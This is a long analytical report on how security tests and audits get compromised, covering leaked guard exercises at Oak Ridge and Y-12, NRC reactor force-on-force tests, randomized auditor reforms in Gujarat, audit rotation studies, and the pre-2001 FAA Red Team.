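The guards might have won even without the leak, since simulations can be wrong. The test was meant to find out, but the leak made that impossible. If the manager had accepted the four wins, he would have had reason to think the simulations too pessimistic and might have approved weaker defences.

He had reason to be suspicious only because someone had predicted the result and the guards did much better than predicted. If a leak had turned a narrow defeat into a narrow win, people would probably have attributed the win to luck.

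### Testimony about earlier tests

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s, under a series of contractors. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would hit, what the target was and whether there would be a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, managers reportedly gave the guards the exact number of attackers about three weeks ahead, enough time to prepare a special plan.

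Witnesses also described cruder methods. Guards had followed the attackers on their preparatory tours of the buildings and parked trucks where they would provide cover. Managers had swapped weaker guards for stronger ones and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Some guards had disabled their laser gear by removing the batteries, putting them in backwards, or covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

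The inspectors found no documents that supported or refuted these accounts, and the witnesses knew of none. Witnesses named two employees of Wackenhut Services, the guard contractor at the time, who denied ever passing on secret information. The two employees said the company focused its training on the site's most vulnerable areas, which were also the areas attacked in the tests, so a guard could mistake good preparation for a leak. This could explain many of the accounts about buildings and targets, but it hardly explains how guards knew the number of attackers.

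Wackenhut also conceded that one of the accused employees knew guards had tampered with laser gear years earlier, and that a company official had admitted using standby guards in the past, a practice the company said it had since addressed. The Inspector General found the testimony "credible and compelling". The testimony is good evidence that guards cheated more than once, but it can't establish how many tests they spoiled.

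Oak Ridge had bought new laser gear in 2000 that recorded enough data to reconstruct each participant's actions and expose some kinds of tampering. But nobody used the data to reconstruct the two tests the inspectors reviewed.

### The contractor's incentives

Wackenhut had guarded Oak Ridge since January 2000. It helped plan the tests in detail, supplied the guards who took part, and earned a fee that depended on an evaluation of its performance. Together, these arrangements gave the company advance knowledge of the attacks and a financial reason to use it. Each can be justified by itself, since planners need people who know the site and a performance fee is meant to reward good work. Experiments with auditors suggest that payment can sway even people who mean to be honest. The Inspector General recommended that the department add safeguards against leaks and reconsider whether one contractor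 should both plan the tests and take part in them.

The financial penalty seems to have been small. At a July 2005 hearing, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *DOE/ESE Security* (2006), Glenn Adler of the Service Employees International Union testified that the incident had cost Wackenhut about $200,000 in fees. The company still received a $2.3 million award fee. Adler's union represented security guards and he was arguing for tougher sanctions, so he had reason to stress the contrast. He also said guards at other DOE sites had told the union their motto was "if you ain't cheating, you ain't competing".

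### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a compromised test can mislead. Suppose a site has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in its defences, an honest test catches 80% of such flaws, and a site without a flaw always passes. The chance that the site has a flaw and still passes is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and the chance that it has no flaw and passes is 0.90. If the site passes, the chance of a flaw is therefore 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2%.

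If the guards know the attack in advance, so that the test catches only 10% of flaws, the same calculation gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.90), or about 9.1%, barely below the starting figure. A manager who believes the test was honest will underestimate the danger by a factor of four.

Repeating a compromised test doesn't help much. About 15 clean results from such tests would provide as much reassurance as one from an honest test. The true number is probably higher, because this estimate assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the flaw, while the same leak would probably hide the same flaw every time.

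If guards lose a test even though they know what is coming, the weakness is very probably real. Leaks mainly make passing results unreliable, and those are the results managers and contractors most want to report.

### The answer key of 2012

On 28 July 2012 three peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached its highly enriched uranium storage building. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012), guards had responded ineptly to alarms, contractors had failed to maintain critical security equipment, and federal overseers had missed early signs of trouble. Its summary of the intrusion does not list rigged exercises as a cause, and a mock battle would not necessarily have exposed the neglected equipment.

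A month later, the department sent inspectors to examine the whole security organisation. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, one of them found a copy of a written security test in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. A sample of the guards was due to take the test the next day, and the copies in circulation included the answers. The inspectors eventually suspended testing so they could rewrite the test.

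The test had spread by email. The inspectors had sent it, encrypted, to "trusted agents" at B&W, which operated Y-12, and at the local federal office, to ask whether the questions suited the site. B&W forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor, by then called WSI-Oak Ridge, who was not a trusted agent. One of that manager's officers emailed it to the shift captains as a study aid, and it passed down the ranks. The officer's email warned against leaving the questions lying around or letting a guard "have these in hand during an audit".

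Everyone at the guard contractor who testified denied any intention to cheat. The DOE Office of Inspector General had no direct evidence against them but found their denials hard to believe, partly because the document's heading identified it as a test. The contractor later handed over a copy of the officer's email that lacked the words about an audit. The officer said he had edited the message, changed his mind and then printed the edited version by mistake. The Inspector General could not determine whether this was true. The contractor fired the officer.

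The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for the weapons plants, blamed a contractor official for abusing his position as a trusted agent. The Inspector General thought the deeper cause was that federal staff at many sites lacked the knowledge to comment on such tests. Y-12's federal security official had said that commenting was not his role, so the contractor ended up reviewing a test of its own work.

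The Inspector General's explanation is more convincing, because the official's conduct explains how this test leaked but not why the contractor needed to see it. This is the familiar trade-off between independence and access. The Navy's submarine programme had its own experts and measurements, whereas the DOE inspectors had to rely on the expertise of the people they were inspecting.

Similar leaks may have gone unnoticed. The B&W official said he had handled test material the same way at another high-security site, though the company later stressed that he had shared it only with guard managers so they could check it. *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 is Nothing New*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes an anonymous tip that guards at Y-12 and elsewhere learned of all in-house tests in advance. POGO could not verify the tip.

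### Mock attackers at commercial reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, has also used force-on-force exercises for decades. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested had failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown. Lyman (2026), a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives these figures in his critical history, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, and adds that the plants had strengthened their security before the tests.

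Lyman says the NRC supplied the mock attackers in those years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) says the industry supplied them, using guards from the same plant, guards from other plants, or police officers, while the NRC chose the targets. This account is more detailed and probably more reliable. If it is right, attackers with good reason to go easy still won almost half the time, which is strong evidence that the defences were weak. It also suggests that having the regulator choose the targets can partly make up for attackers who may not try their hardest.

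According to Lyman, the industry was embarrassed and pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent. After the dispute reached the press, the NRC restored the programme, but the industry proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman believes the NRC was about to accept the proposal when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made doing so politically impossible.

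In 2003 the NRC found that the mock attackers were often not skilled enough, so its staff gave the commissioners five options for improving them. The commissioners chose to let the industry train a standing force. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, gave the contract for this force to the Wackenhut Corporation, which guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants. This was five months after the report on Y-12, where a Wackenhut subsidiary supplied the guards.

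The staff's paper did not mention DOE's written offer to provide an attacking force, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that it should have. But DOE would probably have hired the same subsidiary that guarded Y-12. That subsidiary guarded no commercial reactors, so the conflict of interest would have been smaller, though its own record with tests gave reason for concern.

After protests from Congress and campaigners, the industry made three promises. The manager of the attacking force would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive. The attackers would come from all plants, including those guarded by competitors, and nobody would attack his own plant. The Inspector General considered these steps reasonable but found they could not guarantee complete separation of attackers and defenders. The promises were also voluntary, so the NRC could not enforce them. In March 2006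 the manager who was supposed to keep the two sides apart moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut.

The NRC still selected the targets, approved the attack plans and had its own contractors follow the attackers. The Inspector General's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of a leak. But GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that in one of the three inspections its auditors observed, a lapse in protecting the attack plan might have helped the guards perform better.

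The NRC gave plants ten weeks' notice of each exercise. Advance notice weakened tests at airports too, but a nuclear plant has good reason to know the date, though not the plan of attack. It must provide a second set of guards and make sure nobody mistakes the exercise for a real attack.

The industry also had some influence over how strong an attack the plants had to withstand. The NRC sets this in a standard called the design basis threat, which covers the number of attackers and their weapons, training and tactics. When the NRC revised the standard in 2003, its staff dropped certain weapons from the draft after the industry objected. NRC officials said they made the change because of further analysis of the intelligence. GAO did not reject this explanation, but said the process made it look as if the NRC had based its decision on what the industry thought it could afford.

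### The 2005 law and the 2026 changes

Congress put the exercises into law in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The NRC must conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least once every three years. It must also "mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results", but only as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate". The 2004 intelligence reform law gave officials similar discretion over alternative analysis.

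The NRC has relied on three main safeguards. The attackers come from an independent team, the NRC provides standardised laser gear, and its inspectors write the attack scenarios with little help from the plant. The industry still manages the attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute runs one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra run another. The inspectors and military special operations advisers supervise them.

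In 2025 the guards passed 30 of 33 exercises, failed two and had one marginal result, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. They have failed no more than two a year since 2018. The NRC credits better security for the improvement since the early years. That probably explains much of it, but easier tests would also produce a low failure rate.

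The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC in July 2025 to stop leading exercises at operating plants. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper from February, instead proposed two NRC-led exercises per inspection. The staff argued that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. The commissioners decided on 2 April, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), to keep a single NRC-led exercise for now and hand the exercises over to the plants after 2028.

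| | Until the end of 2025 | 2026 to 2028 | After 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-led exercises per three-year cycle | Two | One | None |
| Who writes the scenario | NRC | NRC, or the plant with NRC approval | The plant |
| Laser gear and attackers | NRC gear; industry team under NRC supervision | No change | NRC to stop providing them; details undecided |
| Outcome | Mainly "effective" or "ineffective" | Described in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses | Undecided |

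There are also arguments for the changes besides cost. The NRC staff said that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that artificial features of an exercise can distort the result. Plants already write the scenarios for their emergency drills. Lower stakes could also reduce the temptation to cheat, which was part of the problem at Y-12. But a plant that faces no formal finding for a failed exercise has less reason to fix the weakness, and the staff acknowledged that people might see the change as reducing accountability.

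Giving up control of the scenario seems riskier than changing the labels. A plant that designs its own test knows what is coming without a leak, and it breaks no rule by choosing an attack it expects to defeat. According to an NRC background paper, none of the three safeguards applies when the agency only observes a plant's own exercise. Unless the NRC adds new safeguards before 2028, its inspectors will watch tests in which the plant controls much of what determines the result. The inspectors could reduce that control by choosing the target and revealing it only to the attackers.

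Lyman calls the decision "legally dubious". The law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations but does not specify who must run the exercises within them, so the NRC may be able to argue that observing is enough. The plan is harder to reconcile with the duty to mitigate conflicts of interest, although the law lets the NRC judge what is necessary. The commissioners told the staff to submit a transition plan by June 2028 and to adjust oversight promptly if safety or performance declines significantly. But if the plants' own exercises are too easy, the results may not show a decline.

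Reliable tests may soon matter more. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed moving reactor security away from prescriptive rules and toward what the agency's announcement described as a performance-based approach. An inspector can check compliance with a prescriptive rule by looking at a fence or counting guards, but under a performance-based rule the plant has to show that its defences would work. NRC staff say in their own paper that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that security plans and other documents do not.

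## Auditors paid by those they inspect: experimental and field evidence

The guard contractor at Y-12 helped plan the tests that affected its own fee, but nobody could measure how much this distorted the results because nobody had run honest versions of the same tests. Researchers have made that kind of comparison for auditors. Like standing red teams, auditors look for faults in organisations that would often prefer them to find none. They depend on those organisations for access and often for pay, and many return year after year. They also produce thousands of similar reports, so researchers can count their findings and sometimes check them.

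Auditors are an imperfect parallel to red teams, because an auditor usually checks a site against a fixed standard, while a red team looks for weaknesses that nobody has listed. Evidence about auditors is therefore more useful for judging whether red teams report honestly than how well they search.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off teams that filed false reports, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in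 a row.

Regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of these plants went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233, chosen at random, came under new rules:

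- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

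Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants that were still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Audit reports under the old system were largely false. For particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the rechecks found that 59% were. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, where the rechecks found only 19%. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, 52 of every 93 plants they passed, or 56%, were over the limit. That is close to the 59% rate among all plants, so a clean report gave the regulator almost no information about whether a plant was within the limit.

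Across all pollutants, audits under the old rules showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than the rechecks did. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, describes a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which obscures the difference between the two. The estimated overall reduction also depends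 partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Honest audit reports changed behaviour mainly at the dirtiest plants, because those plants could expect the regulator to act on them. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit.

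It had not always been clear that the regulator would act on an audit. Manufacturers had gone to court to end the scheme, complaining that the regulator never used the reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the High Court ruled in 2010 that the audits would continue and ordered the regulator to ensure that the data did not "collect dust in the archives".

### Which parts of the package mattered

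The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and rechecks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. With central payment alone, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. Without rechecks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, which could outweigh the threat of rechecks.

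The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while reports under the old rules stayed flat. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They also showed auditors their first-year accuracy scores to explain the bonus, and seeing the scores may itself have changed how auditors reported.

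The experiment rules out the explanation that the new rules simply attracted more honest auditors. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones.

Better incentives achieved a great deal in Gujarat, but inventing a pollution reading is usually deliberate, and an auditor who knows he is lying can stop when the incentives change. A reviewer who has gradually and sincerely come to share the client's view may not respond to a bonus in the same way. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues have argued, in earlier work, that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, better incentives might achieve little.

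The regulator adopted much of the package. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, a revised statewide scheme in January 2015 included random assignment, fees set in advance and rechecks by academic auditors. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits a plant. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures on whether the audits have stayed accurate. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

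India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), copy the random assignment of auditors but leave the size of the fee and the way auditors receive it to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by a project's own developer among an auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. In Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and advocacy group in New Delhi, argues that the harder problem is getting anyone to use the findings, which often go unread.

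### Returning auditors and paying suppliers

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined what happens when the same auditor keeps returning to the same site, which the Gujarat experiment did not test. The sites were factories that supply international brands. Auditors visit them to look for breaches of the brands' codes of conduct, such as child labour, excessive hours or blocked fire exits. The study used records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory with one another and adjusted for differences such as the size of the audit team and the number of earlier audits.

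The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Teams recorded 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when a team member had audited the factory before. Auditors who had taken more of their company's training courses recorded more violations. So did longer-serving auditors, though the increase levelled off with time. Surprise visits turned up slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

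These figures are weaker evidence than the results from Gujarat. Nobody rechecked the factories, so a lower count of violations could mean that auditors overlooked some or that there were fewer to find. Auditors and payers were also not assigned at random. The auditing company said it chose teams mainly by language and availability, and interviews suggested that brands did not consider a factory's record when deciding who paid. Both claims make bias less likely, but a brand might still, for example, ask suppliers to pay once it had stopped worrying about them. Short and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such hidden differences and call for randomised experiments.

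The effect of payment also looks much smaller than in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. A plausible reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and chose the auditing firm carefully, so a supplier that paid for the audit could not easily replace a strict auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays.

Even a small average effect matters, because one missed violation can kill people. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

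### Tenure and rotation in financial auditing

Financial regulators have long worried that auditors grow too close to the companies they audit. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must step down after five years and stay off that company's audit for another five. The rule is meant to prevent this closeness and give the accounts a "fresh look", but it also removes the person who knows them best.

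*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) examined the partner rotation rule using confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors. The data covered 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014 and included 3,852 changes of partner. The researchers judged audit quality by indirect signs, such as later corrections to a company's accounts and faults that inspectors found in the audit.

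An earlier version of *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* found that, on average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's five years and that bringing in a new partner had little benefit. The main exception was that companies announced more corrections in the two years after a change of partner, which might mean that new partners were catching old mistakes. The published version reached the same overall conclusion.

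The change was costly for audit firms, whose hours rose in a new partner's first year while their fees fell. At large, complex clients, the pattern of hours suggests that incoming partners learned the job by shadowing their predecessors in the year before taking over.

Companies that changed their whole audit firm lost more knowledge. In the first year after the change, inspectors were more likely to find fault with the audit, and the researchers think unfamiliarity with the client is a likely reason. The new firms were also more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls, so they may notice old problems and still do a worse audit overall. But companies that change auditors may already have been in trouble, which would make both results more likely.

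Other studies of partner tenure have reached different conclusions. Of those that Gipper and colleagues list, Chen, Lin and Lin (2008) and Manry, Mock and Turner (2008) found that audit quality improved the longer a partner stayed, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that it declined, and Chi and Huang (2005) found that it rose and then fell. Quality would likely rise and then fall if auditors learned a client's business quickly but grew too close to its managers slowly. This pattern would also fit the American result, since the five-year limit may remove partners before the decline begins. But the American study cannot show whether quality would decline later, because all the partners in it leave by the fifth year.

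### Three routes to co-option and their remedies

These studies help separate three ways an auditor or a red team can be co-opted. Money can influence someone doing a one-off job. Personal familiarity can influence a salaried inspector whom the inspected organisation neither pays nor hires. The hope of being rehired can influence someone paid by a third party, if the inspected organisation has a say in the next contract. For an internal red team, the equivalent of the next contract may be a promotion or a transfer.

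| Route | Remedy | Cost in lost knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A common pool pays a fee set in advance | Little directly, but a flat fee discourages extra work at complicated sites |
| Familiarity | Rotate the individuals | Each newcomer has to learn the site again |
| Hope of being hired again | An outside body makes the assignment, for a fixed term that the inspected organisation cannot extend or cut short | The auditor's knowledge goes when the term ends |
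| All three | Another team repeats a random sample of the work | None for the first auditor, who can stay, but the second team must know enough to check the work |

A remedy has to address the particular pressure that compromises auditors, as Gujarat's old three-year limit shows. Audit firms had to leave a plant after three years, yet false reporting was routine. Rotation could have made auditors less friendly with managers, but it didn't change who would hire them next. A firm that lost one client could still expect its reputation for leniency to attract others.

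Paying auditors from a pool loses the least knowledge, but someone has to fund it, and funding outside evaluators of AI models raises the same difficulty. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole package at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

Rotation and fixed terms sacrifice more knowledge when a site is harder to understand. A pollution auditor can learn a textile plant in a few visits, while a team studying submarine noise may need years. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year. Having a newcomer shadow the outgoing auditor also preserves knowledge, but the newcomer may inherit that person's blind spots.

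Random re-testing is the most attractive remedy where expertise is scarce, because it lets experienced auditors stay and rechecking a fairly small share of visits is enough to catch habitual cheating. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies the results of ten visits has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them rechecked.

Re-testing is harder to apply to red teams because two honest teams may find different flaws in the same plan, whereas honest measurements of the same chimney should roughly agree. A disagreement between red teams therefore does not show that either was biased or careless. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from Rahman (2012), in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A sponsor could do this by planting a known weakness in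 a system before the red team arrives. If the team never reports it, the sponsor has reason to ask whether the team missed it or kept quiet.

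## The FAA Red Team before September 2001: findings without follow-up

During the 1990s, a small team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of airlines, reported bad results on airport security year after year, and screening never improved for long. The team had skilled agents and a realistic method, but the FAA lacked a reliable way to act on the findings and check the fixes. In Gujarat, by contrast, honest audits worked partly because the regulator acted on the worst readings.

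### Two kinds of test

The FAA set up its Red Team in 1990, after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. According to the Office of Special Counsel (2003), a federal agency that handles whistleblower disclosures, the team fulfilled commitments the FAA's administrator had made to a presidential commission and to Congress. It had four to eight agents at any time. They worked from headquarters and travelled to airports at home and abroad, where they tried to get simulated bombs and weapons past security. Several foreign governments refused to allow the tests.

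Airlines were then responsible for screening and used contractors to do it. The FAA's field offices also tested the screeners, but under rules meant to be fair to the airlines. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), a field inspector had to put the fake bomb in an uncluttered bag and turn it so that the X-ray operator could easily see it, while the Red Team hid the bomb in a cluttered bag, as a terrorist would.

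In his testimony to the 9/11 Commission, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, Dzakovic (2003) says the team's checkpoint results in 1998 were roughly the inverse of the field offices'. Where a field office reported that screeners caught 90% of test objects, the team found that they caught about 10%, and at one airport about 3%. These exact figures depend on the account of Dzakovic, who led missions for the team from 1995, but the Inspector General, who had the team's files, confirmed that the team reported high failure rates throughout its existence.

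The FAA's own security division had asked for those checkpoint tests, partly to find out whether the field offices' results were valid. The answer was clear, but neither the Inspector General nor the Special Counsel mentions the FAA making the field tests harder afterwards.

### Frankfurt, 1996

The best documented case is a test of checked baggage at Frankfurt in 1996. The team planned to send 60 suitcases with simulated bombs through U.S. airlines' X-ray screening. Screeners missed the first 13. The FAA then suspended the test to give the airlines a chance to improve. When the team resumed a few months later, screeners missed another 18, and Admiral Cathal Flynn, the FAA's head of security, ended the project.

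Stopping after 31 suitcases lost little information about how bad the screening was. If the tests were independent, screeners who caught even 10% of such bombs would have had only about a 4% chance of missing 31 in a row. The second round was also a retest, and it showed no measurable improvement after a warning and a few months' notice.

Dzakovic says that nobody acted on these results and that the team never went back to retest. The Inspector General disputed this, telling the Office of Special Counsel that FAA inspectors had trained the airlines' screeners with X-ray photographs of the bags they had missed. The FAA's regional manager had also met the senior German transport official, after which Germany agreed to add layers of security. The FAA had expected the failures, because the X-ray machines produced poor black-and-white images, and headquarters wanted figures that would persuade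 Congress to pay for better bomb detectors. Dzakovic instead blames inattentive operators for the failures.

The Frankfurt findings reached people who could act, and some of them did. But nobody told the team about this, and neither investigation describes a third round of tests to check whether the training had worked.

### Why the hardest tests could not support a fine

The FAA could fine an airline for poor screening, but the fine would hold up legally only if it was based on a test with standard criteria that the screening contractors knew. The Red Team's methods went beyond those criteria, so the FAA held that the team's findings could not support civil penalties.

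This was fair in principle, because a regulator should not punish a company for breaking a standard that nobody had set. But fines could result only from the field tests, which were too easy to reveal much, and not from the tests that revealed the real weakness. A contractor could therefore avoid fines just by training its screeners to spot a bomb in a nearly empty bag.

The FAA could have used the team's findings to raise the standard, for example by requiring cluttered bags in the field tests too. The Red Team belonged to a larger staff whose duties included turning its findings into stronger security measures. The FAA could also have required any airline that failed a test to pass a retest by a set date, instead of fining it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General says that some fines followed the team's findings, presumably after field offices had gathered their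 own evidence, but it saw no sustained improvement.

The team sent headquarters a written report on every trip, but headquarters did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems. It passed summaries to the field offices that supervised the airports from day to day, but those offices typically did not see the letters of correction it sent to airlines or the airlines' replies. The team's only governing document, a loose "Concept of Operations" from 1994, did not say who was responsible for follow-up, and retesting was generally not the team's job. Equifax and the Office of Personnel Management later left known flaws in their computer networks unfixed in much the same way.

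### Suppression or neglect

About a month after the September 2001 attacks, Dzakovic took his complaint to the Special Counsel. He alleged that Flynn and the team's manager, Leo Boivin, had deliberately suppressed bad results to protect the airlines. The Special Counsel referred the complaint to the Secretary of Transportation, who gave it to his department's Inspector General. The table lists four of the specific allegations.

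| Allegation | Dzakovic's account | The Inspector General's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Boivin censored a report on San Juan airport in 1998 | An airline manager said, "When it gets this busy, we can't do security," and Boivin told Dzakovic to leave this out | The colleague who supposedly heard the remark did not recall it, and Boivin denied giving the order |
| Managers kept the team away from airports that did badly | Return visits tested different things | The team went back to San Juan in 1999, 2000 and 2001 |
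| Managers dropped tests that airports kept failing | By the end the team tested almost nothing but bomb-detection machines | All four main types of test continued, though the team needed to do more aggressive testing |
| An official removed a screener's scores from a 1998 study of training software | The scores made the software look unreliable | No evidence of this, but the study's methods were weak |

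It is still partly unclear whether the team repeated the tests that airports had failed. The Inspector General found a note showing that one return trip was for follow-up, but did not otherwise check.

Dzakovic also objected to the Inspector General's office conducting the investigation. He says he and a former colleague had taken their concerns to that office before the attacks, and that an official there told them it could do nothing without "a dead body and a smoking gun". If so, the office had some stake in the investigation's findings. He adds that it did not interview many of his witnesses. One witness who had agreed to speak anonymously withdrew, citing fear of retaliation.

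The evidence fits neglect better than a cover-up. Written reports of the missions went to headquarters, and Flynn described the Frankfurt results in a letter to the German authorities, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to hide them. Agents who never heard what came of their work could easily conclude that someone was hiding it. The Inspector General called the faults "programmatic weaknesses". The Special Counsel, Elaine Kaplan, described the same findings more strongly, telling the President that the FAA had "grossly mismanaged" the programme, creating a substantial danger to public safety.

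The right remedy depends on whether the cause was suppression or neglect, though Kaplan thought the difference mattered little because security suffered equally. An agency can replace managers who hide results, but if nobody has the duty to follow up, new managers will probably do no better. In its reply, the successor agency addressed accountability by saying it had kept all former Red Team members out of its new testing unit. Kaplan found this unreasonable because the Inspector General had faulted the managers above the team, not its members.

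The FAA's rules at the time let passengers carry small knives, so even screeners who caught every fake gun and bomb might have let the hijackers through. Dzakovic therefore goes too far when he claims in *The Paul Revere Forum*, an earlier public statement, that the September attacks "could and should have been completely avoided".

### Did advance notice help the airports?

In August 1999 Boivin ordered the team to contact the FAA's local security managers before testing CTX machines, which scan checked bags for explosives. He said agents had been arriving to find the machines broken or without a trained operator, which wasted money. He wanted the team to ask whether a machine was working, without giving the date or time of the test.

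Dzakovic says the order to give notice came because the results were so poor, and that it meant a couple of days' warning. On his first two trips after the order, both airports caught everything. He stopped giving notice, and the results fell back to their usual low level.

The Inspector General compared all the CTX results before and after the order and found no appreciable difference, though the failure rate was slightly higher afterwards. Dzakovic had also recorded perfect scores on some trips before the order and a failure on one just after it.

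Neither man's evidence settles the question, because two trips are very few and the Inspector General compared two periods rather than trips with and without notice. Dzakovic says that most agents soon ignored the order and that the team was switching to objects that were harder to recognise. If he is right, many of the later tests were unannounced and the rest were harder, so the average could have hidden a real effect of giving notice. The Inspector General accepted that agents had complied inconsistently, and a record of which airports got a call would have allowed a proper comparison.

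Boivin's reason was plausible, because the Inspector General's testers had often found the machines out of order. But a broken bomb detector is also a security weakness, and according to Dzakovic, the team could officially report results only from working machines and filed the other visits as "non-tests". Leaving out those visits would have made baggage screening look better than it was, even if nobody had tipped off an airport.

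### Covert tests after 2001

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2001 and made screening a federal responsibility. This largely removed the problem with penalties, since an agency can retrain its own staff without proving a violation. But TSA now had to test its own screeners. Its head, Admiral James Loy, promised in February 2003 to give screeners immediate feedback and to track every recommendation. He said the days of reports "that were never acted upon" were over. Dzakovic conceded that the new unit was doing well at feedback, but he doubted that anyone would make sure the problems were fixed.

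GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) supported his doubt, concluding that TSA could do better at mitigating the weaknesses its covert tests found. TSA (2008) replied that the tests probed the system and were "not a test of how good our officers are". That caution applies to all the figures that follow. Good testers look for weak points, so their success rate does not measure how often screeners miss an ordinary weapon. Tests from different years may also differ in difficulty.

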